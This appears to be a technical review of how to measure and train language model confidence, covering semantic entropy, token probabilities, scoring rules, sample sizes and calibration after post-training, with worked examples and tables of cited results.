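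Researchers took the hidden state at the line break after the answer, from a question where the model was unsure, and transplanted it into one where the model was sure. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. The opposite swap raised it. The same transplant one token later had no such effect. Interventions worked best around layers 21 to 26 at the line break, and around layers 30 to 35 at the last token before the rating. Blocking that last token from drawing directly on the question and answer made almost no difference. The model had apparently formed its rating right after the answer, before it was asked for one, and retrieved it later.

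Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the hidden state at the line break. So the model's stated confidence seems to reflect an assessment of its answer that is separate from the token probabilities. On these questions, however, stated confidence had a lower AUROC (0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer (0.75).

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence is closer to a willingness to stand by its answer than to an estimate of being right. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an average AUROC gap of 0.16. Token probabilities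 showed no reliable gap.

Stated confidence may predict abstention better than correctness simply because the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some cutoff. Its confidence would then predict abstention very well even if it were an honest but noisy estimate of being right. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This is good evidence against the explanation, provided that token probabilities capture most of the information the model uses to judge whether it is right. They may not in reasoning models, where the gap was just as large but stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

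Other work looks for the parts of the network that raise the model's stated confidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, took cases where a small model was confidently wrong, replaced its answer in the prompt with the right one, and kept the cases where confidence then fell. They traced the difference in confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Adjusting ten of them in Llama 3.2 3B cut its ECE on a set of factual questions from 0.57 to about 0.02. However, the Brier score after the change was 0.16, which a model that is right a fifth of the time would also get by stating 20% for every answer. The adjustment removed the overconfidence, but these two scores don't show that stated confidence became a better guide to which answers were wrong.

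Miao and Ungar's results raise a concern about asking a model for an answer and its confidence in the same reply. When the models only rated their confidence, the internal directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the models also solved the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions partly opposed each other. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and large reasoning models may differ. Asking for the confidence in a second request is a simple precaution.

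### Training a model to report its confidence

If ordinary rewards leave the stated number free to drift, an obvious fix is to reward the number too. The reward has to be one that a model can't increase by exaggerating. Suppose that an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states *c*. The Brier score charges (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so the expected charge is

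p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on *c*, and the first is smallest when *c* = *p*, so honestly reporting *p* gives the lowest expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. When *p* is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, and stating 0.95 gives 0.36. The plain distance between the confidence and the outcome isn't a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is *p* + *c*(1 − 2*p*), which falls as *c* rises whenever *p* is above one half, so claiming certainty would give the lowest expected score.

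On its own, the Brier score has a loophole. A model could give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state 0, and pay nothing. A method known as RLCR, which Xi and colleagues describe, combines the Brier term with the usual reward for a right answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, the expected reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

This is highest when the model states c = p, and it then equals p², so better answers still pay more.

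*Rewarding Doubt* instead uses a logarithmic rule, which gives a reward of log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more. The penalty for an error at 99% confidence is 4.6, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score directly to the probabilities the model gives to each possible confidence token.

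Another approach is to train the model to state the confidence that a probe reads from its hidden states. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, their average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%, while probes on seven of them separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88. Cacioli then fine-tuned each model to state its probe's scores. For models of up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion, the method closed only 66% of the gap, and that figure was calculated from the probabilities of the confidence tokens, which a user with text-only access can't see.

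Xi and colleagues extended the idea to reasoning models. They sampled 20 replies to each training question, scored each reply with a probe, and replaced the confidence stated in the reply with the probe's score. In one reply, Qwen3-14B named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe scored the reply 0.665, so they kept York in the training text and changed the 85 to 66. They fine-tuned a base model on a filtered set of these texts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.18 to 0.02.

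Replacing the probe's score with the share of the model's answers that were right gave worse results, even though that share is the more accurate label. Xi and colleagues suggest this is probably because the model can learn to report something its hidden states already contain, but has to memorize everything else question by question.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state how often its own samples agreed. The originally planned version of the experiment failed, and the method worked only after a later change.

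### Does trained confidence hold up on new tasks?

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating its actual confidence, but only on the questions used in training. A model trained on trivia could learn that it gets about 70% of the questions right, then keep stating 70% on a subject where it gets 10% right. Results are mixed on whether calibration transfers to new tasks. *Rewarding Doubt* reports better calibration on unseen tasks without further training, but Xi and colleagues cite work by Jang and colleagues in which calibration did not transfer between families of tasks.

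Their own results fall in between. After training on TriviaQA alone, Qwen3-14B had an average ECE of 0.11 on three other sets of factual questions, down from 0.54 before training but well above the 0.02 on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.78 on the other sets, compared with 0.93 on TriviaQA. Training still worked much better on the other sets than fitting a correction curve to the original numbers, which gave an ECE of 0.01 on TriviaQA but 0.27 on the others. ConfTuner did about as well as the probe method on the other sets, with a slightly higher ECE and a better AUROC.

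These new questions were similar to the old ones, since both sets asked for short facts. On a set of mathematics problems, the probe that supplied the training labels still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. A model trained to repeat those probabilities would probably be miscalibrated there too. The objection therefore seems right about calibration but less so about ranking. Trained confidence can help an auditor choose which answers to check on an unfamiliar task, but the auditor shouldn't read a stated 80% as an 80% chance of being correct until they have tested it on questions from that task.

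Self-consistent errors remain a problem even on familiar tasks. Xi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions and asked each test question with the options in four different orders. When the model picked the same wrong answer every time, its average stated confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89 across training methods, and the probe's score was 0.67.

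## What does repeated sampling reveal?

An auditor who doubts a model's stated confidence can ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. If ten requests for the same date return ten different dates, the model is guessing, whatever confidence it states. Sampling needs only text access and still works on the newest commercial models. The standard method draws answers at temperature 1, the only temperature setting that recent Claude models still accept.

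### Semantic entropy step by step

Agreement is easy to count when answers are single words and harder when they are sentences. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers are spread over meanings instead of strings. The version that Farquhar and colleagues tested has four steps.

1. **Sample.** Ask the question ten times at temperature 1. One more answer, drawn at temperature 0.1, stands in for the answer a user would see, and this is the one that gets graded.
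2. **Test entailment.** For a pair of answers, a language model judges whether the first implies the second, and then whether the second implies the first. The judge also gets the question, because "Paris" implies nothing on its own but does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"
3. **Group.** Two answers belong together if each implies the other. A program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
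4. **Compute the entropy.** If a share *p* of the answers falls in a group, that group contributes −*p* ln *p*, and the entropy is the sum over groups.

Suppose ten answers about Australia split into six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne. The entropy is

0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.90 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural, and 0.90 nats is 1.30 bits. The score is 0 when all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. Entropy over exact strings would be 2.30 if the ten answers were all worded differently, even if they all named Canberra.

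An auditor who has log-probabilities can weight each sampled answer by its probability instead of counting answers, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well. Over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now old.

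Longer texts need an extra step, since two sampled biographies may differ because they cover different parts of a life. For GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little written about them online, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropies for each claim. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

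### Scores for a particular answer, and scores without groups

A question's semantic entropy is the same whichever answer the system displays, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores the displayed answer. For each sentence of that answer, it estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, then averages these probabilities. If it judged every contradiction correctly, "Sydney" would score 0.7 in the example, because seven of the ten samples contradict it, and "Canberra" would score 0.4.

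Sorting answers into groups also forces a yes-or-no decision on pairs that only partly agree. Graph-based scores avoid this by using a table of how strongly each answer implies every other, from 0 to 1. The simplest, the degree score, is one minus the average of the table. In the example, 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 of the 100 entries are 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 0.54. A second score sums max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the normalized graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the table. When the groups are perfectly separate, this sum equals the number of groups, here 3. Partial agreement gives values between whole numbers.

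All these scores use repeated answers to one wording of a question, and that wording may lead the model to the same mistake every time. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut et al., 2025) found that a model can be confidently wrong on one version of a question and confidently right on another that depends on the same fact. The paper attributes this to context that keeps the model from retrieving something it has learned. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) measured how much results depend on the prompt and found over 50% inconsistency on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a set of medical questions.

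The SPUQ method rewords the question several times and measures how similar the new answers are to the original one, giving more weight to rewordings closer to the original question. Feng and colleagues give several copies of the model different questions about the same fact. The copies then compare answers in pairs and may revise them. The final entropy calculation gives less weight to copies that revise their answers often.

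Rewording a question could produce disagreement unrelated to the model's uncertainty if the new question no longer requires the answer to the original. In a check of the questions generated in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, about 5% did not require it.

### How many samples are enough?

Ten identical answers look decisive but aren't. If each draw has a chance *q* of giving a different answer, the chance of ten identical ones is (1 − *q*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when

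*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26.

At 95% confidence, ten identical answers still allow up to a 26% chance of a different answer on each draw, and five allow up to 45%. Lowering this limit to 5% takes 59 identical answers, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

Estimating a probability is also expensive. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so for a probability near one half and a margin of 5 percentage points,

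*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2,

or 385 calls for one question. A margin of 10 points takes 97. Six Canberras out of ten are compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.83, so an auditor shouldn't report the 0.6 as if the model had a 60% belief.

Ranking many questions requires much less precision on each, because a noisy score can still put most right answers above most wrong ones. Five or ten samples per question can therefore give a useful AUROC.

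Small samples also make the entropy estimate too low on average, because they miss rare answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a correction from ecology, where researchers have to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. The correction depends on how many answers appeared exactly once. In the 6, 3, 1 split, only one did, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and unseen answers probably hold about a tenth of the probability. A standard formula that uses this coverage raises the entropy estimate from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

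McCabe and colleagues tested a variant of this correction on five open models of up to 12 billion parameters, using the entropy from 100 samples as the true value. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error of ten-sample estimates from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8. The correction matters most when someone reports the entropy itself or compares it with a fixed threshold. If the bias were the same for every question, removing it wouldn't change the ranking. An estimate of the number of distinct meanings, including unseen ones, ranked wrong answers about as well as most of the more complicated methods they tried.

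### Getting by with fewer samples

Plain semantic entropy gives 0 for two identical answers and 0 for ten, although ten are much better evidence. A Bayesian estimate can tell these cases apart. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start from a prior belief about how the model's answers might be distributed, update it with each sample, and report the average entropy under the updated belief. With *K* possible meanings, *N* samples, *c*ⱼ of them with meaning *j*, and a prior weight α for each meaning, this average is

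E[H] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σⱼ (α + cⱼ)/(Kα + N) × ψ(α + cⱼ + 1),

where ψ is a standard function called the digamma. With three possible meanings and α = 1, two identical answers give 0.78 nats and ten give 0.47. The full method also estimates *K* from other questions, and it can keep sampling a question until its entropy estimate is precise enough. Easy questions then take few calls and hard ones take more.

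The method matched the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy with 59% of the samples. Its advantage was largest with few samples. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.77 with two samples, against 0.70 for counting, but with five samples its lead was less than 0.02. The full method also uses the probability of each sampled answer, and Ciosek and colleagues describe these probabilities as key to its good results. An auditor with text-only access can use only the formula above and should expect a smaller reduction in samples.

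*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed in a different way. It groups the sampled answers and gives the model a multiple-choice question whose options are one answer from each group plus "None of the above". It then uses the probability the model assigns to the option that matches the original answer. With two extra samples, this did about as well as some other methods did with 16. On TriviaQA, with eight extra samples, its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94 across seven open models, compared with 0.74 to 0.89 when the model judged its answer without seeing alternatives. This method also needs token probabilities.

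Some early-stopping rules aim instead to find the model's most common answer with as few samples as possible. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) uses a rule that compares only the two leading answers. If they have *v*₁ and *v*₂ votes, the leader's true share of their combined votes has a Beta(*v*₁ + 1, *v*₂ + 1) distribution, and sampling stops once enough of that distribution lies above one half. After four identical answers, 97% of it does, so a rule with a 95% threshold stops there. By the earlier calculation, though, the chance of a different answer on each draw could still be as high as 53%. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) proposes a rule that also uses prior information about how a model's answers are usually distributed. In one experiment it stopped after a single sample at 95% confidence because the models were so consistent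 in general, but a single sample can't show whether a particular question is an exception.

Someone who checks an ordinary 95% test after every sample and stops as soon as it passes will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *CITE* (2026) gives a test for identifying the most common answer, and its error rate stays within the stated limit no matter when sampling stops. The test also works when the leading answer has less than half the votes because the rest are spread over many rare answers.

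### A comparison of 24 methods

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only text, on four models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The open-ended questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, a set of conversations about passages, and the multiple-choice questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each dataset supplied 500 test questions. Methods that sample repeatedly generally used five samples at temperature 1. GPT-5.1 graded the open-ended answers. The table gives the range of averages within each kind of method.

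| Kind of method | Open-ended AUROC | Open-ended ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated once | 0.70–0.77 | 0.14–0.25 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Stated confidence averaged over samples | 0.79–0.83 | 0.09–0.15 | 0.78–0.85 | 0.06–0.16 |
| Pure sampling | 0.76–0.78 | 0.12–0.21 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Comparison of written reasoning | 0.70–0.76 | 0.19–0.28 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.17–0.22 |
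| Debate between copies of the model | 0.72–0.79 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.10–0.14 |
| DiNCo (hybrid) | 0.82 | 0.13 | – | – |
| SteerConf (hybrid) | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| T3 and UF (for multiple choice) | – | – | 0.86 | 0.12–0.13 |

Semantic entropy was the only pure sampling method in the TruthfulQA test. On open-ended questions, its AUROC was 0.76, slightly below the 0.78 of both SelfCheckGPT and the degree score. Methods that test entailment mostly did a little better than those that compare vectors for the answers' general meaning. Wang and Zhang suggest that two answers can be close in general meaning and still conflict on a name or date.

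The clearest result is that stated confidence and agreement between samples work better together than either does alone. Averaging stated confidence over five samples improved results for all four ways of asking for it. The best calibrated method asked for a full distribution over possible answers each time, and averaging lowered its ECE from 0.14 to 0.09. If a model names Canberra in three samples and Sydney in two, the disagreement lowers the average confidence in Canberra, even when every reply states 95% confidence in its own answer.

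Hybrid methods combine such signals in a formula. SteerConf asks the question under several prompts, from very cautious to very confident, and multiplies three numbers: the mean stated confidence, a factor that falls as the stated confidences spread out, and the share of prompts that give the most common answer. For example, five prompts might produce confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, with four of the five answers agreeing. The mean is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.089, and the result is

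0.8 × 1/(1 + 0.089/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.58.

DiNCo also has the model rate rival answers. If it gives Canberra 0.90 and Sydney 0.25, these add up to 1.15, so the method reduces Canberra's confidence to 0.90/1.15 = 0.78. It then averages this with the share of samples that agree, so with six Canberras out of ten the final score is 0.69. (The full formula gives less weight to rivals that duplicate each other or don't contradict the main answer.)

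Combining signals doesn't guarantee an improvement. BSDetector weights agreement across samples at 70% and the model's rating of its own answer at 30%, but its AUROC of 0.78 only matched that of the best methods that use sampling alone. Debate between copies of the model can also fail when copies with the right answer switch to the majority's wrong one.

### Where the ranking changes

The best method depends on the question format. SteerConf had the highest average AUROC on open-ended questions, but on TruthfulQA it fell to 0.77, below two of the methods that ask for confidence only once. T3 and UF did best there because they use the list of options. T3 has the model argue for each option before rating them all. UF replaces the model's chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and checks whether the model still picks it. However, T3 can lower accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 66% of answers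 right with it, compared with about 80% with most of the other methods.

The ranking also depends on the model. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, the degree score had an average AUROC of 0.80 on the open-ended sets, compared with 0.77 for a distribution the model stated in a single request. For GPT-5-mini, the single stated distribution reached 0.82, while the best pure sampling method, SPUQ, reached only 0.77 with five requests. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini may word the same answer in more varied ways, which would weaken methods that compare wordings. Alternatively, fewer of a strong model's mistakes may vary from sample to sample. Either way, results from small open models are a poor guide to which method will work best on a commercial one.

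Averaging over samples can make calibration worse when a model is nearly always right. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, and its confidence after step-by-step reasoning had an ECE of 0.01. Averaging raised the ECE to 0.11 because a few stray answers lowered the confidence. SteerConf had an ECE of 0.44, probably because GPT-5-mini followed the most cautious prompt too closely.

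Several of these differences are small enough to be noise. When 95% of 500 answers are right, only about 25 are wrong, so an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.06. The averages over 12 combinations of model and dataset are more reliable, but the gap of 0.01 between SteerConf and DiNCo is still too small to justify preferring one. The ECE values for pure sampling methods also depend on how Wang and Zhang converted the scores to probabilities. Five samples may understate how well sampling can perform, since its AUROC on Qwen3-4B generally rose with more samples, while averaged stated confidence did not improve steadily.

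### Errors that never vary

Every sampling method relies on wrong answers varying more than right ones. Ganesh and Shokri conclude that detection methods "detect consistency, not correctness". If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten, and its semantic entropy will be 0.

*Too Consistent to Detect* counts a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. It tests error-detection methods on two sets of questions for each model, one where all the wrong answers are self-consistent and one where none are. Four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered science and trivia questions.

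| Method | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. Such an error has an entropy of 0, and no right answer can score lower, so the best possible AUROC is about 0.5. The measured value can be slightly higher because the test draws new samples. The other two rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples at all and still did worse on self-consistent errors. Classifiers trained on hidden states also lost accuracy, but less.

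Self-consistent errors don't seem to go away as models grow. In Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, the number of errors that vary between samples fell sharply with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes, and sampling catches a shrinking share. Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2024 that arbitrary errors were a principal kind of mistake, partly because semantic entropy predicted errors so well. That may have been true of the models they tested and less true of better ones. These studies didn't measure the trend on current frontier models, so applying it to them is an extrapolation.

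The count also depends on the temperature. If the labels in the three-token example from the start are swapped, the most likely token, at 0.77, is wrong. At temperature 1, the chance that 15 samples all agree on it is 2%. At temperature 0.5, its probability rises to 0.94 and the chance of full agreement rises to 40%. Some errors that *Too Consistent to Detect* classes as self-consistent would probably vary at temperature 1. Even at a fixed temperature, 15 identical answers are compatible with an 18% chance of a different answer on each draw.

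Training can also hide uncertainty from repeated sampling. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that the answers of models trained to follow instructions may vary little even when the models are uncertain, which makes semantic entropy misleadingly low. Feng and colleagues found that rewording the question can expose some of these errors. However, a model will probably repeat a misconception it has learned thoroughly, regardless of the wording. Another option is to check the answer with a different model.

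### When variety is harmless

Sampling can also raise a false alarm when answers differ but are all acceptable. In the BSkyB example, Llama 2 70B gave the launch date of the digital service once as "1998" and twice as "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the entailment test put them in separate groups. The entropy of that split is 0.64 nats, and Farquhar and colleagues' method flagged a correct answer as a likely error.

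A looser grouping rule can fix this case. Cao and colleagues also merge two answers when neither contradicts the other, which would group the year with the full date. But a looser rule risks merging answers that differ in a detail that matters, such as "1998" and "1 October 1998" when the user needs the exact day.

When a question has many right answers, entropy can be high even if every sampled answer is correct, and no grouping rule fully solves this problem. Asked ten times to name a river in Africa, a model might give ten different correct answers and reach the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats. McCabe and colleagues built a small test set of such questions, with up to 722 acceptable answers each. BioASQ questions can have up to 15 reference answers. On questions like these, high entropy is weak evidence of an error, and correcting for unseen answers raises the entropy estimate further.

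An auditor can avoid much of this by choosing questions with one right answer and specifying the format, as in "Give the year only". For questions that can't be narrowed, it makes more sense to check each answer separately, for example by asking the model several times whether the Niger is a river in Africa. The samples then vary only if the model is unsure of that fact.

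## What do token probabilities add?

Estimating a probability to within 5 percentage points by sampling can take 385 calls, while an API that returns log-probabilities gives the probability of a one-token answer in a single call. Several of the newest commercial models no longer offer log-probabilities, but some others do, as do many open-weight models. The probability is for a string of tokens, while an auditor usually cares about a claim. Later training can also inflate the probability, and step-by-step reasoning can make it nearly useless.

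### Four basic scores

Suppose a model gives a three-token answer, and the tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. The sequence probability is their product, 0.68, and it shrinks with every extra token. The length-normalised form is the geometric mean:

exp((log 0.90 + log 0.80 + log 0.95)/3) = 0.684^(1/3) = 0.88.

Perplexity, another common score, is 1 divided by this number.

Normalising makes comparisons between short and long answers fairer, but it can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. For example, if 19 of a sentence's 20 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the last, a year, has a probability of 0.30, the sequence probability is 0.25 but the normalised probability is 0.93.

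Token entropy also takes into account the tokens that the model didn't choose. It is −Σ *p* log *p* over the possible next tokens, so probabilities of 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04 give 0.65 nats, compared with 1.10 for three equally likely tokens. If an API returns only the top 20 tokens, the entropy can only be approximated. Each token has its own entropy, so scoring a whole claim requires combining them. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) found that using the highest entropy in a claim worked noticeably better than using the average.

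P(True) requires a second request. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), the prompt gives the model a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability of the token for "True". It doesn't depend on which round number the model tends to write, as a stated confidence does. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples helped, and so did showing the model five of its own sampled answers, at least on short-answer questions.

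### When one meaning has several wordings

A model can be sure of a fact and unsure how to phrase it, and each wording then takes some of the probability.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.40, "It's Canberra" 0.33, "The capital is Canberra" 0.25 and "Sydney" 0.02. It puts 98% of its probability on the right city, but no single answer has a sequence probability above 0.40. Normalising for length doesn't fix this. If the tokens of "It's Canberra" have probabilities of 0.34, 0.99 and 0.98, the normalised score is still 0.69, because the model could easily have started the sentence differently.

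Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced, tries to measure only the model's uncertainty about whether a claim is true. Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about which synonym to use or what to say next, neither of which makes the text less accurate. For each word, the method substitutes the ten most probable words at that position, one at a time, and uses a small entailment model to compare each result with the original.

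Here is an invented example. After "In 1962 she became a", a model writes "doctor", with these alternatives:

| Word | Probability | Compared with "doctor" | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.40 | same | counts as agreement |
| physician | 0.20 | implies it | counts as agreement |
| lawyer | 0.10 | contradicts it | counts as disagreement |
| mother | 0.30 | neither | left out |

The word's score is (0.40 + 0.20)/(0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.86, more than double its raw probability of 0.40. Function words such as "it" and "the" automatically score 1, and a claim's score is the product of its words' scores. "It's Canberra" would therefore score about 0.98.

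Fadeeva and colleagues tested this method on claims from biographies of famous people. On three open models, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for the best of the other token scores and P(True). On GPT-3.5-turbo it was 0.58. They suggest this may be because OpenAI returned at most five alternatives per token at the time. That is probably only part of the explanation, since using five alternatives instead of ten lowered the AUROC by just 0.02 in a separate test, and every other method was also close to chance on GPT-3.5-turbo. The method improves on raw probabilities, but with an AUROC of 0.66 it still misses many errors.

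### What one call can and can't give

The main advantage of token scores is that they require little computation. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, rate the computing needs of sequence probability and token entropy as low, P(True) as medium and semantic entropy as high. They report that the scores requiring less computation often perform about as well as those requiring more. Even claim-conditioned probability, which runs an extra entailment model, added only 3% to 8% to the time needed to write and score 100 biographies. Drawing ten samples takes roughly ten times as much generation as drawing one.

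A single call can also tell a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.999, which ten samples often can't.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret for long answers. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the sequence probability is about 0.05, but this low value doesn't indicate that anything in the text is false. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the whole sequence as often too coarse for judging correctness and a single token as too fine to carry a meaning. Claim-level methods use units between these two sizes, but they require splitting the text into claims and matching each claim to its tokens.

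Each probability depends on the text before it. If a biography starts with the wrong birthplace, the model may give a high probability to the local school it names next, because that school fits the birthplace. The log-probabilities show the alternatives to each token the model wrote, but not how the biography would have continued from a different birthplace. Fadeeva and colleagues found that all the scores got worse as they included more sentences from each text. They suggest that models begin with easy facts and move on to harder ones.

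Repeated sampling doesn't solve this easily, since a second biography may not mention the school. Vashurin and colleagues leave sampling methods out of their claim-level tests for that reason. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the problem by writing a question for each claim and sampling answers to it, but this takes many more calls.

### How later training changes the probabilities

Early results suggested that models start out well calibrated and become less so when developers train them to be helpful. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pre-trained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and that post-training significantly weakened this match. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found a similar loss of calibration after training on human feedback, but a temperature of 2.5, which turns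 a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 when there are two options, largely corrected it on three tests. The training had made the probabilities too extreme, but they still contained useful information.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models on MMLU before and after post-training. Each arrow in the table runs from the base model to the tuned model in its normal chat format.

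| Model | Accuracy | ECE of answer-token probability | ECE of P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.19 → 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.16 → 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.02 → 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.32 |

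The chat format accounts for only about 0.03 of the average 0.16 increase in the answer-token ECE. It matters more for P(True), which was on average 0.16 higher when the proposed answer appeared as the model's own reply than when the same answer came from the user. An auditor can therefore paste the answer into the user's message before asking whether it is true. This lowered the ECE by 0.10 on average, although it made almost no difference for Qwen3 4B.

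Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 short factual questions to five pairs of base and tuned models and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a normalised probability of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors and the tuned models between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. The tuned models also gave many more right answers at that level of probability, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose less steeply, by their counts from 3–4% to 11–26%. That is still a large loss of reliability for someone who trusts every confident answer. Resampling wouldn't catch most of these errors, because repeated samples gave the same false answer for 68% of the tuned models' confident errors.

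By contrast, Tao and colleagues compared 80 models and concluded that post-training improved all three of their uncertainty scores in Qwen3, including the one based on token probabilities. But that score averages over the whole written reply, so it isn't directly comparable with the probability of an answer token.

### Why base models are calibrated at all

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of where the original calibration comes from, for meanings as well as tokens. They sample 50 answers to a question at temperature 1, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. This estimates the total probability of all the wordings of that answer, which a single call can't do. A model is calibrated over meanings if its most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where that answer's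 share is 70%, and likewise for other shares.

Pre-training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose the model puts 70% on its favorite answer in a set of two-option questions and is right on only 60% of them. Its average loss is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696,

and lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce this to 0.673. If the model could easily learn that adjustment, training should already have made it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left. The claim that real training finds all the easy improvements is an assumption, though a plausible one.

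For free-text answers, the model also needs some internal estimate of which answer it is about to give. To make every answer that names Canberra, however it is worded, a little less likely, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, before the wording is fixed. The estimate is easy to form when the answer is a capital city, but hard when it is the result of a long calculation.

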